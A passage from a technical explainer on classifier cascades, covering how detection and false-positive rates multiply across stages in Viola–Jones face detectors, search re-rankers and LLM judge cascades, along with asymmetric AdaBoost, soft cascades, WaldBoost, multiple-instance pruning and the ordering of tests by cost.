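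Of the 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second time. If the two results had been independent, about 11 of these patients would have tested positive twice, but 63 did. Requiring two positive results would have given a false positive rate of 4.8 per cent, not the 0.8 per cent expected from multiplying the two rates. Presumably some of these patients had another source of bleeding, which the test would pick up each time.

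Repeating the same test is an extreme case of overlapping errors, and stages that examine different evidence should overlap less. In a face detector, training each stage on the false positives of the earlier ones also helps reduce this overlap. But some non-faces still look more like faces than others, and these tend to get through several stages.

### The ceiling set by early stages

Splitting the product for D after any stage j gives

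D = (d₁ · … · dⱼ) · (dⱼ₊₁ · … · d_K) ≤ d₁ · … · dⱼ

Later stages can't recover a face that an earlier stage has rejected, so the detection rate of the first j stages is a ceiling for the whole cascade. If the first two stages keep 99 and 97 per cent of the faces that reach them, the cascade can't find more than about 96 per cent of faces, even if every later stage is perfect. Early stages don't set a similar limit on reducing false positives, because stage 30 can still reject a non-face that passed stage 2.

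Because of this ceiling, Viola and Jones had to remove stages from the end of their cascade to complete its ROC curve. The points towards the right of the curve therefore come from cascades with fewer stages.

A judge cascade that filters out dangerous answers has the same limit. If a cheap model flags 90 per cent of the dangerous answers and a stronger model confirms 95 per cent of those, the cascade catches 85.5 per cent. Replacing the stronger model with a perfect one would raise this only to 90 per cent, because ten in every hundred dangerous answers never reach it. Fanshawe and colleagues point out the equivalent problem in medicine, where a false negative on an insensitive first test stops the patient from getting a better second test.

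Giving rejected cases another chance might raise the ceiling. In the bowel cancer data, the first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the two tests were independent, counting a patient as ill after a positive result on either one would raise the detection rate to 99 per cent. It stayed at 90 per cent because the second test also missed the cancer that the first had missed. Ten cancers are far too few to estimate the rate well, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 98 per cent. Still, one would expect a smaller gain than independence predicts. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among patients whom the first one cleared, and these are the patients a second chance is meant to help.

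### Keep the best k: the same ceiling

A search engine that passes on its top k documents has no fixed threshold, but a relevant document below rank k is just as lost as a rejected face. Suppose the index contains eight pages that are relevant to a query. The first stage includes six of them in its 1,000 candidates, and the re-ranker puts three of the six in its top ten. The final recall is 3/8, which is again a product of conditional rates:

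3/8 = 6/8 × 3/6

A perfect re-ranker would put all six in the top ten, and recall would rise to 6/8.

The proof is short. *LUCid* (2026), which deals with searching the history of a user's earlier sessions, writes R for the set of relevant items, Z_k for the k candidates from the first stage and Z_m for the m items that the re-ranker selects from them. Since everything in Z_m is also in Z_k,

|R ∩ Z_m| ≤ |R ∩ Z_k|

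so the re-ranker can't return more relevant items than the candidate set contains. Dividing both sides by the number of relevant items turns this into a statement about recall.

Search researchers call this problem "bounded recall". According to *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), it particularly affects questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer. Some documents needed for an intermediate step relate to the question only indirectly, so the first stage ranks them low.

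False positives work differently under this rule because the number of documents passed on is fixed, so every place that a relevant page doesn't take goes to an irrelevant one. A stage that returns m documents, r of them relevant, returns m − r false positives. In the example above, the first stage passes on 994 irrelevant pages and the re-ranker keeps seven of them. If the whole index has only two pages relevant to a query, a top ten must contain at least eight irrelevant pages, however many stages the engine has. A face detector, by contrast, can report nothing when an image contains no faces.

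Multiplying the stages' recalls gives the exact final recall for a single query, but search engineers usually report recall averaged over many queries, and the product of those averages may not equal the average final recall. Suppose both stages keep every relevant page for one query and half of the relevant pages that reach them for another. The final recalls are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. Each stage's average recall is 0.75, and multiplying the two gives only 0.5625. The product is too low here because the query that was hard for the first stage was also hard for the second.

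The ceiling holds only if later stages are limited to the documents that the first stage passed on. Some newer systems drop this restriction. *Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* (2025) describes adaptive re-ranking, which uses an index of the similarities between documents. When the re-ranker gives a document a high score, the system fetches similar documents from the whole collection and scores those too. This assumes that documents similar to a relevant one are likely to be relevant, so the system would still miss a relevant page that resembles none of the good candidates. *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) likewise presents the method as a way to recover documents that an imprecise first stage ignored.

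### Accept when confident: errors average

In a judge cascade that escalates uncertain cases, each case leaves exactly once, with the verdict of one judge. The total number of errors is therefore the sum of the errors made at each exit. Let qᵢ be the share of all cases that judge i settles, and eᵢ the share of those cases on which its verdict is wrong. If every case gets a verdict, the overall error rate is

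E = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + q_K e_K

The following example has three judges and 1,000 answer pairs.

| Judge | Pairs settled | Error rate on those pairs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| Middle | 250 | 8% | 20 |
| Strong | 150 | 12% | 18 |
| Whole cascade | 1,000 | 6.8% | 68 |

If the last judge may abstain, the cascade's error rate is the sum divided by the coverage, q₁ + … + q_K. If the strong judge settles only 100 of its 150 pairs, with an error rate of 9 per cent, the cascade makes 59 errors in 950 verdicts, or 6.2 per cent.

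The overall error rate is a weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and highest error rates in the column. Adding judges can't reduce it to a few in a million, the way adding stages reduces false positives in a face detector, because no second judge checks a verdict that has already left the cascade. For the same reason, small errors don't build up. A cascade of 38 judges, each right on 99 per cent of the cases it settles, would be right on 99 per cent overall, not the 68 per cent you would get by multiplying the 38 rates together.

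Each share qᵢ is a product. The middle judge receives 40 per cent of the pairs and settles 62.5 per cent of those, so its share is 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.25. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, use this structure to predict the accuracy of a cascade of language models. For each model, they multiply the probability that a case leaves the cascade with that model's answer by the model's average confidence in those answers, then add up the results. Using confidence in place of measured accuracy works only if the confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90 per cent of the answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. They also assume that the chance of a model escalating a case depends only on whether the model just before it did so. This is a weaker assumption than independence, since neighbouring models may still find the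 same cases hard.

The error rates eᵢ in the sum are conditional too. Suppose the strong judge gets 6 per cent wrong when tested on all 1,000 pairs. Using that figure in the sum instead of 12 per cent would give a total of 5.9 per cent, which is too low. The judge does worse inside the cascade because the other judges have already decided the easy pairs. Zellinger and Thomson call this "adverse selection", a term from insurance, where the people most likely to make a claim are also the most likely to buy a policy.

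The first judge's confident errors set a lower limit on the cascade's total errors. In the example, they account for 30 of the 68 wrong verdicts, so even if the other two judges were perfect, the error rate would fall only from 6.8 to 3 per cent. Raising the first judge's confidence threshold would send some of the 30 pairs to the later judges, but only those on which its confidence fell below the new threshold.

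Zellinger and Thomson found that GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, gave its answer the maximum raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7 per cent of the validation questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. A threshold on this score cannot separate these answers, so the cascade must either accept them all, including the wrong ones, or escalate them all.

### Shared blind spots

The benefit of escalation depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Suppose a cheap judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 pairs and a stronger one is wrong on 60. Their errors could overlap no more than chance would predict, or the cheap judge could also be wrong on all 60 pairs that the stronger judge gets wrong.

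| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges wrong | 6 | 60 |
| Only the cheap judge wrong | 94 | 40 |
| Only the strong judge wrong | 54 | 0 |

The first row shows the number of pairs that both judges get wrong, so these errors remain whichever pairs the cascade escalates. The second row shows how many errors the strong judge could correct if the cascade escalated exactly the right pairs, which is 94 for independent judges and 40 for judges with fully shared errors. The error rate would then be 0.6 per cent for independent judges and 6 per cent for judges with fully shared errors.

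The third row determines whether a cascade can be more accurate than using the strong judge for everything. Both arrangements give the same verdict on escalated pairs, so the cascade can gain accuracy only on pairs that the cheap judge settles correctly and the strong judge would have got wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give this as the reason the cascades they tested saved money but added little accuracy. When the two judges' errors are fully shared, there are no such pairs, and the cascade can at best match the strong judge at a lower cost.

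These figures are invented, but large overlaps do occur. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine LLM judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. No cascade built from those judges could have had an error rate below 5.1 per cent on that set without abstaining.

Errors that both judges share do the most damage when the first judge is confident. Suppose an answer contains a wrong figure with a convincing but invented reference, and the first judge prefers it with a confidence of 0.97. At a threshold of 0.90, the verdict is final. Raising the threshold to 0.98 sends the pair to the stronger judge, which may make the same error because of the same reference. The developer then pays for a second judgment that doesn't correct the error.

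This also means the most accurate second judge isn't always the best one to escalate to. Suppose the cheap judge in the table escalates 200 pairs, including 70 of its 100 errors, so the other 30 errors are final. If the strong judge's errors are fully shared and spread evenly over the cheap judge's, it repeats 42 of the 70, and the cascade makes 72 errors in total. A judge that is wrong on 12 per cent of all pairs is less accurate than even the cheap judge, but if its errors are independent of the cheap judge's errors and confidence, it gets about 24 of the 200 escalated pairs wrong, for a total of 54. A developer can't expect full independence from a real second judge, though. Rao and Callison-Burch looked for different mistakes in a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, a quite different design from an LLM judge, and found that LLM judges still repeated most of its confident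 errors.

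## Where to set the rejection thresholds

Multiplying the stages' detection rates gives the share of faces a detector will keep, but the designer must still decide where in the cascade to lose the rest. Suppose the detector may miss 50 of every 1,000 faces. If the designer allows most of those misses in the first few features, the early thresholds can be high, and the detector rejects most non-faces after very little computation, but on weak evidence. If the designer allows most of them near the end, the detector has more evidence for each rejection but computes many more features per window.

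Viola and Jones's original procedure sets a minimum detection rate for every stage. According to Zhang and Viola's *Multiple-Instance Pruning For Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors*, the designers in practice tried to lose no faces until that became impossible, then gave up one face at a time. Zhang and Viola mainly criticize this and several later methods for having no way to determine which faces are best to lose.

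### Making a missed face cost more

Viola and Jones pointed out a drawback of lowering a stage's threshold after training. AdaBoost chooses features to minimize total errors, counting a missed face the same as a false positive. Lowering the threshold then moves the stage to a part of the ROC curve that the features were not chosen specifically for. A different set of features might also keep 99 per cent of faces while letting through fewer non-faces.

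In asymmetric AdaBoost, Viola and Jones penalize a missed face r times as heavily as a false positive during training. They found that simply giving each face r times as much weight at the start was only somewhat effective, because the extra weight affects just the first feature selected.

The reason lies in the version of AdaBoost they used here, in which a feature's vote can be stronger on one side of its threshold than on the other. Let W₊ be the total weight of the faces on one side and W₋ that of the non-faces. The vote on that side is

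h = ½ log(W₊ / W₋)

On each side, the next round multiplies the weight of each face by e^(−h) and that of each non-face by e^h. Both totals become √(W₊W₋), so faces and non-faces have equal weight on that side, whatever the ratio was before. In the following invented example, faces start with four times the weight of non-faces.

| Side of the threshold | Faces before | Non-faces before | Faces after | Non-faces after |
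|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes "face" | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Votes "non-face" | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.314 | 0.314 |

After one round, the four-to-one advantage is gone, and the second feature is chosen as if both errors were equally bad. Viola and Jones therefore spread the extra weight over all T rounds. Before each round, they multiply the weight of every face by r^(1/2T) and divide the weight of every non-face by the same number. This increases the weight of a face relative to a non-face by a factor of r^(1/T) each round, or r over the whole training. With four rounds and r = 16, faces have twice the weight of non-faces at the start of every round, if the two classes began with equal weight.

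Viola and Jones first tested asymmetric AdaBoost on classifiers with only four features, trained on 1,500 faces and 5,000 non-faces. At a detection rate of 99 per cent, it let through about 20 per cent fewer non-faces than the version with extra weight only at the start. A stage that had passed on half of all non-faces would now pass on about 40 per cent, leaving fewer for every later stage to process.

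Viola and Jones then trained two full detectors, adding stages to each until it made fewer than 100 false detections on a validation set. This took 34 stages with conventional boosting and 38 with asymmetric AdaBoost. On the MIT+CMU test set, the asymmetric detector made half as many false detections at a detection rate of 91 per cent. They call such comparisons "useful but potentially risky", because each detector's early stages determine which non-faces its later stages learn from. The asymmetric detector also had four more stages, which may account for some of the improvement. The experiment with four features is a cleaner test of the training method, because every classifier was trained on the same data.

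Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro (2015), in *Shedding Light on the Asymmetric Learning Capability of AdaBoost*, dispute the claim that initial weights lose their effect. They show that the weights remain part of the error bound that AdaBoost minimizes in every round. If the early features have strongly favoured faces, later ones may concentrate on non-faces, but they still contribute to the same overall balance. Viola and Jones had derived the same bound, so the disagreement is about how well a classifier with few features approaches it.

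The two pairs of researchers also analyse different versions of the algorithm. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro concentrate on the simpler one described earlier. Each of its rounds gives correctly and wrongly classified windows equal total weight, but does not do the same for faces and non-faces. With the numbers in the table above, faces would still have about 70 per cent of the total weight after the first round.

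To test their claim, Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro varied the initial weights on an artificial dataset with overlapping classes. With equal weight on both classes, AdaBoost missed 31.6 per cent of positives and wrongly accepted 29.2 per cent of negatives. With seven eighths of the weight on positives, it missed 7.6 per cent and wrongly accepted 66.4 per cent. Error rates shifted similarly on credit, diabetes and spam data. This is good evidence that the initial weights have a lasting effect, but it doesn't show that they produce a better ROC curve, because lowering an ordinary classifier's threshold also reduces misses and increases false acceptances. The results also don't include asymmetric AdaBoost for comparison.

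Their practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that Asymmetric AdaBoost needs the number of rounds in advance because it spreads the extra weight over exactly that many. The usual training procedure adds features to a stage until it meets its targets, so the number of features isn't known beforehand. With initial weights alone, training can stop after any round.

Several other researchers proposed ways to make AdaBoost treat the two errors differently. In *Asymmetric Boosting*, Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2007) derived an algorithm from a cost-weighted loss and reported that it outperformed asymmetric AdaBoost and seven other variants on face detection. Landesa-Vázquez and Alba-Castro consider it theoretically solid but much more complex and computationally demanding than the original.

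### The soft cascade: keeping a running score

Even with better features, the designer must still choose a target for every stage. Bourdev and Brandt removed the stages in *Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade* (2005). They objected that a hard stage reduces its result to a yes or no, so the next stage gets no information about whether a window passed easily or barely.

A hard cascade rejects a window that scores 5 points above the threshold in the first stage and 0.1 points below it in the second. It passes another window that scores 0.1 points above both thresholds, although the evidence for a face is far weaker. If the second stage added its margin to the first stage's, the rejected window would total 4.9 points and the accepted one 0.2.

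Hard stages are also slow to tune, because changing an early one means retraining all the later ones on new false positives.

A soft cascade is one long classifier, trained with AdaBoost, that may have hundreds or thousands of weak classifiers. After each one, the detector adds its vote to a running score:

s(t) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_t h_t(x)

If s(t) is below the rejection threshold θ(t), the detector discards the window. Otherwise it computes the next feature. A strong early score can therefore make up for a weak result later, and the detector can reject a window after any feature.

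This design needs hundreds of thresholds instead of 38, so Bourdev and Brandt calculate them from a list of permitted losses, which they call the rejection distribution vector. Its entry v_t is the share of faces that the detector may lose at step t, and the entries add up to the total permitted loss. If the detector has to keep 95 per cent of faces, they add up to 0.05. With the classifier already trained, a program goes through the following steps for each t, using a set of labelled windows:

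1. Among the weak classifiers not yet placed, find the one that best separates the average running scores of faces and non-faces, and put it next.
2. Add its vote to the score of every remaining window.
3. Raise the threshold θ(t) as far as possible without losing more than v₁ + … + v_t of the faces in total.
4. Remove the windows that fall below the threshold.

Bourdev and Brandt take the vector from a family of exponential curves, v_t = C·e^(γt/T), where T is the number of weak classifiers and C scales the entries to the required sum. The designer chooses only γ. A negative value puts most of the losses near the beginning, and a positive value puts them near the end.

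For any one value of γ, changing the total permitted loss and the final threshold gives different combinations of detection rate and false positives. Each combination also has a speed, measured as the average number of features computed per window. Adding speed as a third axis turns the ROC curve into what Bourdev and Brandt call the ROC surface. Because the features are already trained, a designer can compute many points on this surface and choose, for example, the most accurate detector that runs within a given time.

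Zhang and Viola measured part of this trade-off with their own soft cascade of 700 weak classifiers. For each of five values of γ, they set thresholds that kept 97.2 per cent of the training faces, then ran the detector on 3,859 web images containing 3,652 faces. In the following table, the middle column is calculated from the exponential formula, and the last column gives their measurements.

| γ | Half of the permitted losses occur by feature | Average features per window |
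|---|---|---|
| −16 | 30 | 8.46 |
| −8 | 61 | 10.22 |
| −4 | 118 | 13.17 |
| 0 | 350 | 22.75 |
| 4 | 582 | 56.83 |

Moving the losses from the end to the beginning made the detector nearly seven times faster. All the settings in this test found roughly 90 per cent of the faces at the false positive levels compared, with only small differences between them.

Bourdev and Brandt's detector was more sensitive to the choice of γ. At its more accurate setting, it computed an average of 37.1 features per window. A faster setting reduced this to 25, but Zhang and Viola report that accuracy dropped significantly. They attribute the difference between the two detectors to the underlying soft cascade, so a value of γ that works for one classifier may not work for another.

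The original Viola–Jones cascade had 6,061 features and computed ten per window on average. Bourdev and Brandt's soft cascade reached high accuracy with 4,943 features but was slower at both settings. The researchers trained these detectors on different data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of removing the stages. Zhang and Viola also object to the exponential family itself as "arbitrary and non-optimal", because it sets how many faces to reject at each step regardless of whether those faces are worth keeping.

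### WaldBoost: stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A detector could check after each feature whether the evidence is sufficient to stop, instead of fixing in advance how many faces to lose at each step. Statisticians studied this kind of problem long before it was applied to faces. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented the method now known as the sequential probability ratio test.

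Let x₁, …, x_t be the first t measurements of a window. The test compares how probable they are for non-faces and for faces:

R_t = p(x₁, …, x_t | non-face) / p(x₁, …, x_t | face)

It then uses two limits, A and B:

- if R_t ≥ A, reject the window;
- if R_t ≤ B, accept it as a face;
- otherwise, take another measurement.

For a desired detection rate d and false positive rate f, Wald's approximate limits are A = (1 − f)/(1 − d) and B = f/d. With d = 0.99 and f = 0.01, the test rejects a window once its measurements are 99 times as probable for a non-face as for a face, and accepts it once they are 99 times as probable for a face as for a non-face.

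Suppose each measurement is a check that 80 per cent of faces and 40 per cent of non-faces pass. A pass multiplies R by 0.4/0.8, or one half, and a failure multiplies it by 0.6/0.2, or three. Five failures in a row multiply R by 3⁵, or 243, which is enough to reject the window. Seven passes in a row are enough to accept it. A window with mixed results needs more checks. If the checks are independent, formulas in course notes from the LTCC, a mathematics teaching centre, give an average of about 12 checks for a non-face and 13 for a face. These are slight underestimates, because the formulas leave out how far the last result takes R past the limit. A test with a fixed number of checks would need 30 to keep both error rates below 1 per cent.

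The limit A controls how many faces the test loses, for a simple reason. Every sequence of measurements that leads to rejection is at least A times as probable for a non-face as for a face. Adding up all these sequences gives

P(reject | non-face) ≥ A · P(reject | face)

The left side can't be more than 1, so the test rejects at most 1/A of faces. With A = 100, that is at most 1 per cent, however many measurements the test takes. Because faces are rare, a detector gains little from accepting them early, so it can set B to zero and use only the upper limit, which turns the test into a rule for early rejection.

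In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as the sequential test's needs fewer measurements on average, either when the case is a face or when it isn't. The result applies when the measurements are independent and all follow the same distribution, which is one of two the statistician knows in advance (Skibinsky, 1963, *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*).

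Rectangle features don't meet these conditions. Two features that both compare the eyes with the cheeks give related results, and each feature has its own distribution. The bound on missed faces still holds, because its proof compares whole sequences and doesn't assume independence. The LTCC notes state the identity behind the bound for any sequence of variables. However, the proof of speed no longer applies, and computing R still requires the joint probability of all the measurements. With 100 features, even if each has only two possible results, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to estimate their probabilities from examples.

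*WaldBoost* (Šochman and Matas, 2005) uses AdaBoost to get around these problems. AdaBoost chooses and orders the features, which someone would otherwise have to do before using Wald's test. Its running score replaces the long list of measurements. WaldBoost estimates the distribution of that score among the training faces and among the non-faces, and uses the ratio of the two estimates in place of R_t.

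This is reasonable because AdaBoost's score approximates half the logarithm of the odds that a window is a face. A higher score means a lower R, so the rule "reject if R is at least A" becomes "reject if the running score is below a threshold". WaldBoost uses the same kind of thresholds as a soft cascade, but sets them from the evidence at each step instead of from a chosen curve.

The estimates also introduce errors. Suppose a range of scores contains 5 per cent of non-faces and 0.05 per cent of faces, so that R is 100. Among 5,000 training faces, only two or three would fall in that range, and one more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. Zhang and Viola criticize WaldBoost for this, and add that poor estimates are a particular problem for the first few thresholds and can lead to low detection rates on new images.

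The bound of 1/A doesn't automatically hold for WaldBoost either. The proof is for the ratio of complete sequences, while WaldBoost uses only the current score and checks it again after each feature. Each check may wrongly reject a small share of faces, and these losses can add up. Šochman and Matas therefore describe the trade-off between time and errors as only near optimal.

Šochman and Matas report that WaldBoost was faster on average than the best existing face detectors, with comparable detection rates. In Zhang and Viola's summary of published results, WaldBoost has 600 features and computes an average of 13.9 per window, well below the 37.1 of the soft cascade but above the 10 listed for Viola and Jones. Zhang and Viola also consider its detection rates measurably lower than those of the most accurate detectors. Part of its speed may therefore come from rejecting faces that other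 detectors would have found, since a detector that has to keep ambiguous windows usually computes more features.

### Multiple-instance pruning: working back from the final verdict

Zhang and Viola's own method, published in 2007, relies on the fact that even the complete classifier misses some faces, because its final threshold has to be high enough to keep false positives down. Computing all 700 features for these faces is wasteful, since the detector will reject them anyway. The early thresholds therefore only need to keep the faces that the complete classifier would accept.

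They first turn this into a simple method called direct backward pruning. It runs the complete classifier on all the training windows labelled as faces and discards those that score below the final threshold, θ(T). Each earlier threshold is then the lowest running score among the remaining windows at that step:

θ(t) = min s_j(t), over all windows j labelled as faces with s_j(T) > θ(T)

On the training data, no labelled face window that the complete detector accepts ever scores below a threshold, so the pruned detector accepts exactly the same face windows. Zhang and Viola point out that no soft cascade that keeps all of these windows can be faster unless it orders the features differently.

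The method can go further because a detector doesn't need to accept every window around a face. Windows that differ slightly in position or size may all count as correct detections, and there are typically tens of them for each face. One is enough. Multiple-instance pruning therefore treats the windows around a face as a group and protects only the best one at each step:

θ(t) = min over accepted faces i of [ max s_j(t), over the remaining windows j of face i ]

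The inner maximum is the score of the best remaining window for each face, and the outer minimum is the lowest of these scores. The program sets the threshold a tiny amount below that minimum so that the window with that score can pass. It then removes all windows below the threshold and moves on to the next step.

The following invented example has two faces, three steps and a final threshold of zero.

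| Window | Score after step 1 | Score after step 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A, first window | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Face A, second window | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Face A, third window | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Face B, first window | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Face B, second window | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Keeping every window would require a threshold of −4 after the first step and −3 after the second. Direct backward pruning ignores face A's third window, which fails in the end, and sets the thresholds at −2 and −1. Multiple-instance pruning takes each face's best score after the first step, which is 1 for face A and 2 for face B. It sets the first threshold at the lower of these, 1. Only the first window of each face remains, so the second threshold is −1.

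The example also shows that the method may not find the best combination of thresholds. With a first threshold of 0, face B's second window would have survived, and the second threshold could have been 1. Zhang and Viola acknowledge that delaying a rejection may allow a better threshold later. They set the thresholds in order, each as high as possible, because searching for the best combination could take a lot of computation.

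The training set had more than 20,000 web images, with about 10,000 faces and over two billion non-face windows. A detector that kept every labelled face window computed hundreds of features per window on average. The next table gives the results of both pruning methods on a version of the MIT+CMU test set with 125 images and 483 faces.

| Detection rate | False detections | Features per window, direct backward pruning | Features per window, multiple-instance pruning |
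|---|---|---|---|
| 95.2% | 95 | 36.13 | 16.11 |
| 94.6% | 51 | 35.78 | 16.06 |
| 93.2% | 32 | 35.76 | 16.80 |
| 92.5% | 20 | 34.93 | 18.60 |
| 91.7% | 8 | 29.22 | 16.96 |
| 90.3% | 7 | 28.91 | 15.53 |
| 88.8% | 5 | 26.72 | 14.59 |

Setting the thresholds to keep one acceptable window per face, instead of all of them, cuts the average number of features evaluated from about 36 to 16 at a detection rate of 94.6 per cent. Both versions use the same trained classifier, so the difference comes entirely from the thresholds.

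A higher detection rate always takes more computation with direct backward pruning, but with multiple-instance pruning, raising the rate from 92.5 to 93.2 per cent makes the detector faster. Lowering the final threshold adds faces that the cascade must keep, which tends to lower the early thresholds. It also adds acceptable windows for each face, and the best of a larger group may score higher at an early step, which allows higher early thresholds. Here the effect of the extra windows was stronger.

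Zhang and Viola also compared their method with Bourdev and Brandt's exponential curves in the test on web images described above. Multiple-instance pruning computed 11.25 features per window and had the best combination of detection rate and false positives. The curve with γ = 4 took five times as much computation and was less accurate. Two of the curves were faster, at 8.46 and 10.22 features per window, so Zhang and Viola recommend the exponential curves when speed matters most. Their own method lets the user set the final detection rate but not the speed.

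### Inheriting the final classifier's mistakes

Multiple-instance pruning uses the final classifier's decisions instead of human labels to determine which faces to protect from early rejection. Zhang and Viola argue that these decisions are more useful than the labels. Any large training set contains mistakes, and if someone has labelled a patch of leaves as a face, a rule that protects every labelled face would keep the thresholds low enough to let it through. The final classifier will often reject such a window, in which case it doesn't affect the thresholds.

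But the method also fails to protect real faces that the final classifier can't recognize. If the classifier misses most backlit faces, the early thresholds aren't set to keep them, even if the first features would have let many of them through. This does no harm while the final classifier stays the same, because those faces would be lost anyway. If someone later adds a better final classifier to the same early features, the thresholds have to be set again, because the old ones may reject faces that the new classifier could have found.

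The same problem can arise when a cheap language model screens answers for a stronger judge. Suppose the strong judge flags 900 of 1,000 dangerous answers, and the developer sets the cheap model's threshold just low enough to pass on all 900. Some of the other 100 may fall below it, though a slightly lower threshold would have kept them. If a person later replaces the strong judge, they will never see the rejected answers, though a careful reader might have recognized them as dangerous.

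Early rejection only removes windows that the complete classifier would have examined, so with the same final threshold it can't increase the number of non-faces accepted, even on new images. The guarantee about faces is weaker because it covers only the training data. A new face may end with a high score but have a lower partial score at some stage than any training face did, and the threshold at that stage would then reject it.

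A counting argument gives a rough limit on the risk that an early threshold rejects a new face the complete classifier would accept. This can happen only if the face would have set one of the thresholds had it been in the training set. With 700 thresholds, at most 700 faces can have set one. If about 9,700 faces determine the thresholds and the new face comes from the same source, the chance of losing it is at most about 7 per cent. It is probably much lower, since one face may set many thresholds in a row. The argument assumes that the classifier hasn't learned from the faces used to set its thresholds, but Zhang and Viola used the same training data for both.

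In their tests, pruning caused no practical loss of accuracy on the MIT+CMU images, which they hadn't used in training. The detector as a whole was less stable. With the same final threshold, it found 97.2 per cent of the faces in the training set, 94.6 per cent in MIT+CMU and only about 90 per cent in a larger and more difficult set of web images. Most of this decline probably comes from the complete classifier, since pruning had so little effect on MIT+CMU. But that result is weak evidence for how pruning would affect very different images, such as security camera footage. A designer would need new labelled examples to check the thresholds on those.

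## What each stage costs and when a cascade pays

A cascade saves computation only if its early stages settle enough cases to make up for the time they take. This depends on c, the computation each stage uses, which can be measured in features, seconds or dollars, and p, the share of the cases reaching a stage that it passes on to the next stage.

### The average cost of a case

Every case goes through the first stage and costs at least c₁. A share p₁ also goes through the second stage, which adds p₁c₂ to the average. The third stage receives a share p₁p₂, and so on, so the expected cost per case is

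C = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + p₁p₂p₃c₄ + …

This formula is exact, like the products for error rates, because each p is a conditional rate. It also applies to a judge cascade, where p is the share of cases a judge escalates.

Viola and Jones use this formula to count features. They can treat p as equal to the false positive rate because faces are so rare. Their paper gives the sizes of the first seven stages but the rejection rates of only the first two. The following table assumes that every later stage passes on half of the windows it receives.

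| Stage | Features in the stage | Share of windows reaching it | Features added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 5% | 1.3 |
| 5 to 7 | 150 | 2.5%, then falling | 2.2 |
| 8 to 38 | 5,848 | 0.3%, then falling | 1.2 |
| Whole cascade | 6,060 | | 14.1 |

The first two stages together have 12 features and account for half of the computation. The last 31 stages contain 97 per cent of the features but add only about one to the average number evaluated.

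On the MIT+CMU test set, however, the real detector computed an average of only eight features per window. The first three rows of the table add up to 9.5, even before counting later stages, so the two published rejection rates can't both describe the test images. If the second stage still passed on a fifth of its windows, the first stage must have passed on at most 40 per cent, not 50, because 2 + p₁ × (10 + 0.2 × 25) could be at most 8. Presumably Viola and Jones measured the rejection rates on other, harder non-faces.

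The average number of features computed per window depends on the images being scanned. The effect can be large, because p₁, the share of windows that pass the first stage, multiplies the number of features computed in all later stages. In the table, a window that passes the first stage needs about 24 more features on average. If the first stage passed 30 per cent of the windows in a photograph, the detector would compute about nine features per window, compared with about 19 if it passed 70 per cent.

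The average number of features computed per window also varies between cascades built by the same method. Saberian and Vasconcelos trained a Viola–Jones cascade with 20 stages and the usual targets for each stage, and it computed 45.33 features per window on the MIT+CMU images. They used different training images and didn't adjust the first stages by hand. Their version of WaldBoost computed 28.80 features per window, about twice the published figure of 13.9. A published average is therefore a poor guide to how many features someone else's cascade will compute.

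### Which test should go first

Suppose a case has to pass two tests, and the designer can run them in either order. Test A costs 1 and rejects 50 per cent of cases. Test B costs 3 and rejects 90 per cent. The same cases survive in the end, but the costs differ:

- A first: 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5
- B first: 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.1

Test B rejects far more cases, but running A first is cheaper. In general, A should go first if

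c_A + p_A·c_B < c_B + p_B·c_A

Rearranging gives

c_A / (1 − p_A) < c_B / (1 − p_B)

Since 1 − p is the share of cases that a test rejects, each side is a test's cost divided by its probability of rejecting a case. This ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for test A and 3/0.9 = 3.3 for test B, so A goes first. The cheaper test should not always go first. If A rejected only 10 per cent of cases, its ratio would be 10, and running it first would cost 3.7, compared with 3.1 for running B first.

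The same rule orders any number of independent tests, from the lowest ratio to the highest. Swapping two neighbouring tests changes neither the cost of the tests before them nor the share of cases that reach the tests after them, so the comparison above applies to any neighbouring pair. Swapping saves money whenever the later test has the lower ratio, and repeating such swaps sorts the whole list.

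With only two tests, independence doesn't matter, because the cost depends only on how many cases the first test rejects. With three or more, the rule can fail if tests overlap. Suppose test A is as before, test B costs 2 and rejects 60 per cent of cases, and test C costs 2.5 and rejects 50 per cent. Measured separately, their ratios are 2, 3.3 and 5, so the rule gives the order A, B, C. But suppose B rejects everything A rejects, plus another 10 per cent of all cases. After A has run, B rejects only a fifth of the remaining cases, so its ratio rises to 10. If C's rejections are independent of A's, C's ratio is still 5 and C should go second. The order A, C, B costs 2.75, compared with 3 for A, B, C. A designer should therefore recalculate the ratios after choosing each test, using only the remaining cases. Even this step-by-step choice may miss the best order when tests overlap.

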